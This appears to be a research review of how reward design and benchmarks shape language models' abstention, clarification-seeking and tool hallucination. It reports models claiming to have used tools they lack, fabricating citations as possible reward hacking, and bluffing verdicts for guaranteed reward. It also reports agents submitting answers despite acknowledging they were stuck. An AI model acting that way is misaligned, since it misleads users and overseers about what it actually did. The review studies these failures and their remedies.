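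### Opposite results from the same kind of training

The two runs for each model used the same algorithm, number of steps, length limit and reward formula, though the reward for abstaining never applied in the run without unanswerable problems. In the run that included them, roughly 90% of the training set was still solvable. So whether this kind of reasoning training suppressed or taught abstention depended on the set of problems. This is better evidence about the cause than any of the matched pairs, because the researchers deliberately changed one thing. It also fits the gains that Tsvilodub and colleagues got from training on mostly unanswerable questions.

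The size of the "tax" may differ in ordinary RLVR, however. The standard run apparently also attached the instruction to say "I don't know" to thousands of solvable problems, where following it was never rewarded. The models could have learned to ignore that instruction, and the tests used the same reply format. Models trained without the instruction might lose less of their willingness to abstain. The scoring was also strict, because a response counted as a refusal only if "I don't know" was in the answer box. A model that explained what was missing but didn't use the phrase would not have counted as refusing.

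The tests by Shi and colleagues can't establish that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge rather than relying on superficial cues, though they take the gains on SelfAware as evidence of this. All five answerable sets consist of mathematics, with some physics, so a model that replied "I don't know" to anything that didn't look like a mathematics problem could also score 99% on SelfAware. Testing the same models on ordinary trivia questions would show whether they had become too cautious.

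### Why would the habit spread to unanswerable questions?

There is good evidence that training only on solvable problems can reduce abstention on unanswerable ones. Shi and colleagues found this reduction in four models, and Tong and colleagues found a similar one in Qwen3-8B. How the habit of answering spreads to unanswerable problems is still conjecture.

The simplest explanation is that the same weights determine how likely the model is to say "I don't know" on both solvable and unanswerable problems. Training that makes this response less likely on solvable problems will also make it less likely on unanswerable ones, unless the model has learned to treat the two differently, and a training set with no unanswerable problems doesn't teach it to. Alternatively, the model may learn that anything resembling a mathematics problem has an answer, which would explain why Gu and colleagues' checking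 prompt raised abstention so much.

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a third route, through the model's reasoning. GRPO gives a whole response one advantage based on the final answer, so when that answer is right, training also reinforces any false statements the model made while reaching it. The researchers trained six open models on factual and reading-comprehension questions, extracted false claims from the correct responses, and turned each claim into a multiple-choice question.

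After training had reinforced a false claim, the models chose it 4.8 percentage points more often on average. For false claims from questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.2 points. When "None of the above" was the right answer, the models picked it about 30% of the time before the claim was reinforced and 22% afterwards. The effect was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted the claim later in the same response. Adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the effect by only half a point.

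The effect was generally strongest on hard questions, where few responses were correct. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest this is because GRPO gives rare correct answers larger advantages, as in the group with a single lucky guess.

Something similar could happen with assumptions. Suppose a model overlooks the 25% discount stated in the original problem about Kyle's book, assumes that shops usually take off 25%, and answers $26. It gets the full reward, and training reinforces the assumption along with the arithmetic. If this happens often, the model may become more willing to assume values in general, though Atmakuru and Goyal did not test that. The effect may be narrower, since they found no consistent fall in how often models chose "None of the above" for false claims from questions outside the training set. But this is only weak evidence, because rejecting an option isn't the same as saying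 that a question can't be answered.

Research on teaching models to refuse may help explain how far such habits spread. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on what a model knows about the subject from those that don't. After being trained to refuse questions that had led it to false answers not based on such knowledge, a Llama model refused 82% of new questions of that type, but only 28% of questions that led to false answers based on it. The paper attributes this to a pattern in the model's internal activity that is shared by the false answers not based on knowledge, whereas the activity behind the others varies with the subject.

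Problems with a missing condition may also share such a pattern, since probes trained on SUM worked on UMWP. If so, that would help explain why learning to abstain on SUM carried over so well to UMWP. This training might carry over less well to questions about facts that the model has only partly learned.

### Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that benchmarks put developers under the same pressure. It traces false answers back to the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because the model can't work out an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's birthday from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong after this stage, even if the text contains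 no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know these facts. The paper uses exams to explain why this hasn't fully happened. A student who leaves a question blank gets nothing, so bluffing can only help. By the same formal argument as for the training reward, abstaining is never the best response as long as some answer has a chance of being right. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits its uncertainty.

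The researchers reviewed ten benchmarks used in popular leaderboards, including GPQA, SWE-bench (a test of fixing software bugs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4, since it doesn't help the user, while a fair response with factual errors could score 5 or 6.

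A benchmark doesn't change a model's weights the way a training reward does. It works through the developers, who compare versions of a model and tend to keep the ones that score higher. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, compare two OpenAI models on the factual questions of SimpleQA:

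| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, shows the same pattern. GPT-5's small thinking model, GPT-5-mini, got 22% of questions right and 26% wrong, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. On accuracy alone, o4-mini looks slightly better, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. When told that only correct answers earned credit and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test was therefore due to abstaining, not to knowing less.

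The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce false answers on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. But with a point deducted for each wrong answer, all four scores rose, and GPT-5's went from 5 to 28 out of 100. A developer who judged the method by accuracy would have rejected it, even though it made every model more reliable.

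They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, which they call an open rubric, and doing this in the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and older versions of the American SAT. With the penalty stated, the method helped at every penalty tested, including zero. At zero, though, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show that abstaining no longer lowered accuracy. Stating the penalty also wasn't enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

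The formal argument applies only if some answer would be marked correct, so it doesn't strictly cover the dog's dose. If a grader knew that the question had no answer, a guess would earn no points. But a faulty exam question usually still has an entry in the answer key. If Kyle's discount had been left out by accident, the key would still list $26, and a model that guessed 25% would get the point. Benchmarks can also reward abstaining on underdetermined questions. Kalai and colleagues mention BBQ, a test of social bias that asks, for example, which of two people seen fleeing an explosion planted the bomb. The correct choice is that nobody can tell. Stanford's HELM project includes BBQ in its safety leaderboard but not in the capabilities leaderboard that it lists first.

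Scoring does seem to change what developers do. In Meta's 2025 KDD Cup, a competition for question-answering systems, a correct answer earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes how one team trained its model to say "I don't know" to questions its system had answered wrongly. The team used labelled examples first, then pairs of better and worse responses, and finally GRPO with a reward that matched the contest's scoring. This is only one team, but it reacted as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

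### Objections to the incentive argument

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, a model's inability to retrieve a fact and its incentive to guess, but don't separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions on law, science and medicine, and registered the predictions in advance. Open models made up citations at a rate of 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations also raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not, on the whole, in base models.

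Both results fit the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise the fabrication rate most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it didn't. A model may also invent sources simply because it has learned to follow instructions and the user asked for them. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that proving it would require changing the reward during training. Shi and colleagues came close to this for mathematics problems with missing conditions by adding problems on which only abstention was rewarded.

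Wei Xing, writing in The Conversation, doubts that better benchmarks would be enough. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that a model needs more computing power to work out whether it is certain enough to answer than to guess. OpenAI did release a model that declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, so commercial pressure doesn't rule out abstention. The argument about computing power is also weaker for questions with a missing condition, where guessing can take more computation, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 on word problems with a number removed.

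## Do reasoning agents act, or invent tools, when they should stop?

Reasoning agents often act when they should stop, but it is less clear how much their reasoning causes this. Training a small model to think before using tools made it invent tools far more often. But raising the effort setting of an already trained coding agent barely changed how often it edited code that already worked.

An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web search, a database query or a program that edits files. It can abstain in more ways than a model that only answers questions. If an owner asks for her dog's prednisone dose, an agent with access to the vet's records should first look up the dog's weight. If the records don't include it, the agent should ask her rather than order 50 mg on a guess.

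*AgentAbstain* adds cases in which no available tool can do the job, an essential tool keeps failing, or two sources contradict each other. The agent should then report the problem. Presenting a workaround as a finished result does not count as abstaining. A coding agent asked to fix a bug that no longer exists abstains by submitting no code changes.

*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks made impossible by hiding a tool that successful attempts had relied on. Agents wrongly carried on at rates of up to 73.9%.

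### Inventing a tool

Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, tested whether stronger reasoning makes models more likely to act or invent tools when they should stop. They had GPT-4o write two requests that needed each of 296 tools, then removed requests that a model could answer from its own knowledge. In one condition, the user names the tool, but the model has no tools. In the other, the user describes a task, and the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

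When a user told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool it didn't have, the model claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The hallucination rate is the share of requests on which a model claims to have the missing tool, calls it, or answers as though it had called it. DeepSeek-R1 judged the responses.

The researchers then trained this Qwen model with GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require several tools. Hallucination rose along with the reward. They also trained a version that called tools without writing out any reasoning first, and tried two remedies on the version that did reason:

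| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool | SynTool reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then act | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use missing tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

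The two training runs used the same data, reward and settings, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the reasoning step. But the reasoning version's reward also rose much more during training, by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other version. Any model that improved that much on SynTool might become just as likely to call tools, because SynTool always provides the tools it needs. Comparing the two versions at checkpoints with the same reward would help to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of learning the task better.

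Training on GSM8K word problems, which involve no tools, also raised both hallucination rates as accuracy improved, so practice at calling tools can't be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show that reasoning itself is responsible, because every problem in that training set had an answer.

General damage to the model is an unlikely cause. After the SynTool training, its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than 3 points, and its score on a separate tool-use test rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

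The researchers also looked for a cause in the model's internal activity. After the mathematics training, activity had changed much more on tool requests than on mathematics problems, which they interpret as collateral damage. But the explanation doesn't seem to cover both cases, because after the SynTool training activity had changed by similar amounts on tool tasks and mathematics, even though that model invented tools almost every time.

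### Other models, and the thinking switch

Yin and colleagues ran the same test on pairs of existing models. The first two rows compare one set of weights with thinking off and on, and the rest compare an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model.

| Models | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
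| Qwen3-4B Instruct → Thinking | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct → Thinking | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct → Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct → R1 distilled | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct → R1 distilled | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |

All 16 rates went up, and that consistency is more convincing than most of the individual differences. With 296 requests, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four responses and the rise from 46.6% to 50.7% is twelve, so either could be due to chance. Qwen3-8B's increase of 61 hallucinations with an irrelevant tool is too large to be chance, so switching thinking on did harm in at least one case.

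### What the remedies cost

Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given made almost no difference. The instruction ruled out one action but didn't include an alternative.

Preference training worked better. The researchers trained the model on pairs of responses, favoring those that admitted a tool was missing over those that invented one, and correct calls to an available tool over refusals to use it. This cut hallucination substantially, but the model also lost nearly half of the reward it had gained from reinforcement learning, and it still invented tools more often than it had before any training. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but two remedies tried on one 7B model are limited evidence for such a general claim.

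### Fixing a bug that is already fixed

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 real bug reports from open-source Python projects after applying the correct fix for each. The agents could run the code and read its version history, where the fix was the latest change. They could add tests or documentation, but any other edit counted as a failure. This situation is common in practice, and the researchers cite earlier work in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports.

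The five models tested made unneeded edits in 35–65% of cases. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's effort setting from low to extra high hardly helped. The share of cases in which it correctly left the code alone rose from 61.5% to 63.3%, 64.3% and then 65.8%, with 95% intervals of about 7 points either way. In the main experiment, which apparently used the extra-high setting and the same prompt, the share was 60.5%, so two runs at one setting differed by more than the runs at the lowest and highest settings did.

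The wording of the prompt mattered far more. These are the shares of cases in which two of the agents correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or, if it is gone, say so and change nothing | 80.5% | 88.5% |

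Gloaguen and colleagues used a judge model to determine what Sonnet did in each run. When the agent was given only the bug report, it acknowledged in just 26% of the runs that ended in unneeded edits that the bug was already fixed. Most of these failures therefore began with the agent not discovering the fix, as in Gu and colleagues' experiment with missing conditions. In 87% of these runs, the agent changed code to deal with a similar problem that nobody had reported.

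Telling Sonnet to reproduce the bug made it notice more often that the bug was already fixed, in 79.5% of runs, but it left the code alone in only 65.5%. When the prompt also allowed it to change nothing, it noticed in 81.0% of runs and left the code alone in 80.5%. The judge missed a quarter of the behaviors that people had labelled in a sample, but the contrast between the prompts is large. Agents that know a bug is gone apparently also need to know that changing nothing counts as success.

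However, the better prompt also made the agents stop more often when the code still needed fixing. In a second test, the researchers applied a failed fix written by a weaker model to 150 tasks, so the agent still had work to do. With the bug report alone, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With the prompt that allowed the agents to leave the code unchanged, Sonnet did so in 81.3% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 93.6%. The share of bugs fixed fell from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini.

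The agents thus did badly on half-fixed code even before the prompt changed. Without the failed fix, they solved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks. They also left code alone more often when it was still broken than when it was correct, although the two sets of tasks differ. Some of their apparent good judgment about correct code may just reflect that they readily assumed an earlier change had solved the problem.

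On bugs that nobody had tried to fix, the prompt did no harm. Sonnet fixed 72.5% of these with it and 72.0% without it.

### Training, budget, task or generation?

The two papers mostly vary different things, which may be why they seem to disagree about reasoning. The largest increases in invented tools came from training, whereas the coding experiment varied the effort of one finished model that was already thinking. It didn't test a model without reasoning training, so it can't show whether such training caused the unneeded edits. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that it did, because most of the tasks used in reinforcement learning require a change to the code. That would be the same problem as in SynTool, where every task requires a tool.

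When Yin and colleagues kept the weights fixed, three of the four increases were under 5 points. The exception was Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool. So the papers' results on thinking with fixed weights differ less than their conclusions suggest.

The tasks also differ in whether extra reasoning can turn up new information. A coding agent can run the program and see that the bug is gone, but a model with no tools has nothing to investigate. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that higher effort shifted agents' reasoning away from drawing conclusions and towards retrieving, interpreting and checking information. That should help with a stale bug report, and it might offset any stronger tendency to act. But letting models keep searching lowered abstention in DECLINECRAFT, so more investigation doesn't always help.

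A model's generation probably affects how often it fails. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is much larger and more recent than the trained Qwen2.5, invented tools in 4.4% of requests without tools, compared with 90.2% for Qwen2.5. But it still did worse than its instruction-tuned relative, so the pattern still appears in newer models.

### Do agents ask for what is missing?

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect of effort than the coding test did, using the same model, GPT-5.4 mini. Agents received ambiguous questions and could ask a simulated user which meaning was intended. There were five effort levels, from none to extra high. Above the low setting, the agent asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends.

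The researchers suggest that the model used the extra tokens to compose a better answer instead of considering whether to ask. Since the model was the same, the contrast with the coding test probably comes from the task. The model can run code to check whether a bug is gone, but thinking longer won't help it determine which film called *Casino Royale* a user means.

Their alternative makes the agent estimate whether a question is worth asking. It lists possible meanings, simulates the user's replies, and asks only if

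value of asking > value of acting now

Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking the user a question subtracts 0.1. Answering immediately scores 0.5 on average, and asking first scores 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the user can correct a wrong answer, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, answering first scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 on average, so the agent should answer without asking.

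In a test of household planning, a Llama model using this method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Extra computation can evidently improve an agent's decisions about whether to ask questions if the method applies the computation to those decisions.

Agents differ enormously in how often they ask. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user. These are the shares of runs in which four of the models used it:

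| Model | General tool use | Office work | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Not asking was sometimes reasonable, because agents could reliably infer the missing information in 35 of the 100 coding tasks. But GPT-5.2's success rate on the coding tasks rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask questions, while Sonnet's stayed at 79%.

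Here too, instructions changed how often models asked questions. Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 runs when the prompt described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a very busy user. Pu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 asked the most questions when they prompted it to plan explicitly before acting, so some forms of deliberation seem to encourage questions.

Whether an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that runs the agent, passes it the tools' outputs and manages what it can read. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on tasks with missing or ambiguous information. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in one harness and in 8.5–10.7% in the other three. The harness made more difference than the model, so it is risky to attribute an agent's failure to ask to its reasoning.

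When the researchers left out the rules about what an agent was allowed to do, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks but never followed the intended rules while doing so. It is hard to blame agents for breaking rules they were not given, but the result shows that finishing a task is poor evidence that an agent had all the information it needed.

### Noticing the gap without asking

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, put three to five gaps or contradictions in each of 300 coding and database tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the database tasks. In three attempts, it solved 90.7% of them with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing.

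That drop exaggerates how rarely Claude asked, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Claude asked about 61% of the gaps. If a task has four gaps and the agent has a 61% chance of asking about each, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time. On the coding tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps.

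Investigation helped Claude find the gaps. It asked about 61% of them when it could look at the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. But it didn't always act on what it found. In 45% of one class of its failures, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

Agents that write research reports behave similarly. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as dates, places and technical terms from research questions. The agents often failed to notice that something was missing, and when they did notice, they often proceeded without asking. Their search queries drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. The reports met users' needs less well, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader who checked the sources would find little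 wrong.

Training can make agents ask more questions, and more useful ones. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps it found. On new tasks, the model asked better questions and solved more problems. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, although each test set had only 30 tasks.

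*Asking What Matters* (2026) describes another model trained to ask, which matched GPT-5's success on software tasks while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. These results suggest that an agent can be made more honest about what it lacks without becoming less useful. But asking a user is easier than the missing-tool test, because the user's answer gives the agent what it needs to finish, while an agent without the right tool can only report that it is stuck.

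## Can paying models to abstain fix the problem, and at what cost?

Rewarding models for abstaining makes them abstain much more often, but they usually lose some correct answers too. A small model can stop answering altogether if the penalty for a wrong answer is too high for its accuracy. In the better experiments, models avoided several wrong answers for each correct answer they lost.

### Paying for a verdict and paying for doubt

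Developers can reward abstention in two ways. One is to add questions labelled unanswerable and reward the model for recognising them. Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of their training problems with such questions, and Tsvilodub and colleagues used the SURE reward. The other is to keep the questions answerable and give some reward for "I don't know" on any of them, because the model may get the answer wrong.

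With labelled questions, abstaining is simply the correct answer to some of the training set. Suppose a model gives probability *q* to a problem being unanswerable, and would solve it with probability *p* if it is not. Abstaining then earns *q* on average and answering earns (1 − *q*)*p*, so abstaining pays when

*q* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

This reward favors abstaining when *q* exceeds 47% on a problem that the model would solve nine times in ten, but the threshold falls to about 5% on one that it would solve one time in twenty. So even with perfect labels, the reward favors abstaining on hard problems that the model only slightly suspects are unanswerable, which may explain some of the accuracy that Shi and colleagues' models lost.

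Rewarding abstention doesn't require labels showing which questions are unanswerable. If the question about the dog's dose happened to be in the training set, a model that asked for her weight would earn the reward for abstaining, as long as the grading program recognised the request as an abstention. But most training questions have answers, and from those a model learns which of its answers tend to be wrong. That may not teach it to notice when a question leaves out necessary information, such as the dog's weight.

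### The confidence at which an answer pays

Let a correct answer earn *r*, an abstention *b* and a wrong answer 0. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *pr* on average, so answering pays when

*p* > *b* / *r*

With *r* = 1 and *b* = 0.3, the model should answer whenever it has a better than 30% chance of being right. Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has *b* = 0, so the model should answer if it has any chance of being right.

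Many methods leave abstention at 0 and subtract a penalty λ for a wrong answer. As in selective answering, an answer then pays when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). A developer who wants answers only above a target confidence *t* can solve for the penalty:

λ = *t* / (1 − *t*)

A target of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a target of 75% requires 3, and a target of 90% requires 9. With a penalty of 1, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the model should give it. With a penalty of 3, the same answer scores 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so the model should abstain.

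The two formulas are equivalent. Adding λ to all three payoffs gives 1 + λ for a correct answer, λ for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so the ratio *b*/*r* is again λ/(1 + λ). The added constant doesn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's average.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) call training with this reward "reinforced hesitation". They suggest a penalty of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, where a model would need 99% confidence to answer. It may not be possible to train a model with a penalty that high.

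### What a ternary reward buys

A ternary reward has separate values for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used +1, 0 and −1, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the model's confidence is above 50%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with GRPO.

The earlier example had a group of eight responses, with two correct answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". When only correct answers were rewarded, the abstention had an advantage of −0.58. With the ternary reward, the average reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.86, so the advantage is +0.44 for the abstention, +1.60 for each correct answer and −0.73 for each wrong one. The seven answers now have an average advantage of −0.06, so training shifts the model slightly away from answering, which is appropriate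 when only two of seven attempts succeed. If none of the eight responses is correct, the old reward gives the model nothing to learn from, whereas the ternary reward still favors abstaining over a wrong answer.

The table shows results averaged over four sets of factual questions, with and without supplied documents. Each cell lists the percentage of all questions answered correctly, then the percentage answered wrongly. The binary reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

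| | Before training | Binary reward | Ternary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7 / 61.4 | 28.6 / 70.6 | 18.6 / 12.9 |
| Llama, from memory | 32.1 / 53.1 | 36.7 / 63.3 | 31.0 / 20.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 | 47.9 / 50.1 | 37.6 / 14.6 |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 | 52.2 / 47.7 | 44.4 / 18.8 |

Models trained with the ternary reward gave 6 to 10 fewer correct answers per 100 questions than those trained with the binary reward, and 29 to 58 fewer wrong ones. Most users would accept that trade, but in three of the four rows the model trained with the ternary reward gave fewer correct answers than it did before any training.

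The models also declined questions selectively. Qwen was right on 27% of the questions it answered from memory before training and 59% afterwards. Wei and colleagues compared the ternary reward with a method called R-Tuning. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 responses to each training question, relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was correct, and trained the model to imitate the labels. With this method, Qwen gave about as many wrong answers from memory (11.3%) as with the ternary reward, but only about half as many correct ones (9.8%).

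### How much should an abstention earn?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the reward at +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward *b* for abstaining. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability *p* of being correct is above (1 + *b*)/2. They trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical entrance exam questions, to which they added an "I don't know" option. The table cells give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

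| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Granite 2B | Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

The untrained Granite model got 46.8% right when it had to answer every question. That accuracy lies between the 37.5% and 50% thresholds, where its abstentions jump from 7% to 78%. Qwen got 67.5% right, just above the highest threshold in the table, and never collapsed. A developer could have predicted both outcomes from the models' accuracy before training. Following the abstract's advice to use rewards from about −0.25 to 0.3 would have left Granite answering nothing at the top of that range.

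Qwen's results look weaker when compared with those of the untrained model, which got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong when given the option to abstain. After training with a reward of 0 for abstaining, the model gave about ten fewer correct answers per 100 and no fewer wrong ones. With a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer correct answers and 17 fewer wrong ones, which is no gain if a mistake does as much harm as a correct answer does good. The test had only about 100 questions, so these differences are imprecise.

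On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so the reward had almost no abstentions to reinforce. The same was probably true of Shi and colleagues' smallest model. After reinforcement learning alone, Granite answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and abstained on none.

The researchers then tried training the model, before reinforcement learning, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers had been replaced with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of questions right and 26% wrong. Jha and colleagues describe this as halving the wrong answers for a loss of about ten points of accuracy, which is true compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model trained by reinforcement learning alone, this version got 31 fewer questions right per 100 and 8 fewer wrong.

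### The condition in "Honesty Is a Race"

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, worked out when GRPO pushes a model towards a response with a guaranteed reward. In their programming task, the model reads a Python function and can answer BUGGY, giving an input on which the function fails. It receives a reward of *r* if a checker confirms the failure. The model can also answer CORRECT, which receives a reward of *b* without any check, even when the model is bluffing about a buggy function.

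If attempts to find the bug succeed with probability *p*, the simplest comparison says that honesty should survive when *pr*/*b* > 1. The full condition for one training step to make the model more honest, under some simplifying assumptions, is

*p̃r* / *b* > 1 + κ, where κ = *s* × (*W*ₒ*c*) / (*W*ₜ*b*)

The symbols mean the following:

- *p̃* is the success rate of the model's attempts on buggy programs, weighted by *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model answers BUGGY. A program that always gets the same verdict has no weight, because GRPO learns about the verdict only from groups that contain both.
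- *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ are the sums of *h*(1 − *h*) over the buggy programs and over the correct ones. They measure how unsettled the model's verdicts still are in each class.
- *c* is how much more the right verdict pays than the wrong one, on average, on correct programs.
- *s* is how far a training step on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to a step on other buggy programs.
- κ combines these into the pull of the correct programs, on which CORRECT is the right answer.

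For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, *p̃* was 0.67 and κ was 0.92. With *b* = 0.3, honesty would rise from the start only if *r* exceeded 0.3 × 1.92 / 0.67 = 0.86. The run used *r* = 0.51, which passed the simple test (*pr*/*b* was 1.25), but the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% within 30 steps. By step 100 it had recovered to only 39%, as the verdicts on correct programs settled and κ shrank.

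Setting the reward too high also did damage. With *r* = 1.225, the model flagged 93% of buggy programs as buggy, but it also flagged more than half of the correct ones, up from a fifth before training.

### The same rule applied to "I don't know"

Bottman and Oblomkov also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. "I don't know" is the only response whose reward is certain, so punishing mistakes too hard can make the model collapse into falsely claiming ignorance. Because every problem has an answer, the experiment provides no evidence about whether a model will invent a missing number.

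This training set has no questions on which "I don't know" is right, so κ is zero and the condition becomes λ < *p*/(1 − *p*). The model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered, which puts the limit at 2.34. The outcomes after 100 steps were:

| Penalty | Confidence needed | Problems on which the model abstained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 65% | 3% |
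| 2.93 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 90% | at least 99% (two runs) |

With the highest penalty, the model learned to abstain on every problem, even those it had solved in all eight samples before training, where answering would probably have earned a higher reward. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a model trained with reinforced hesitation likewise abstained too often for a time under one penalty and on every question under a harsher one. A penalty of 100 for medical questions therefore looks risky unless the model is already right nearly all the time.

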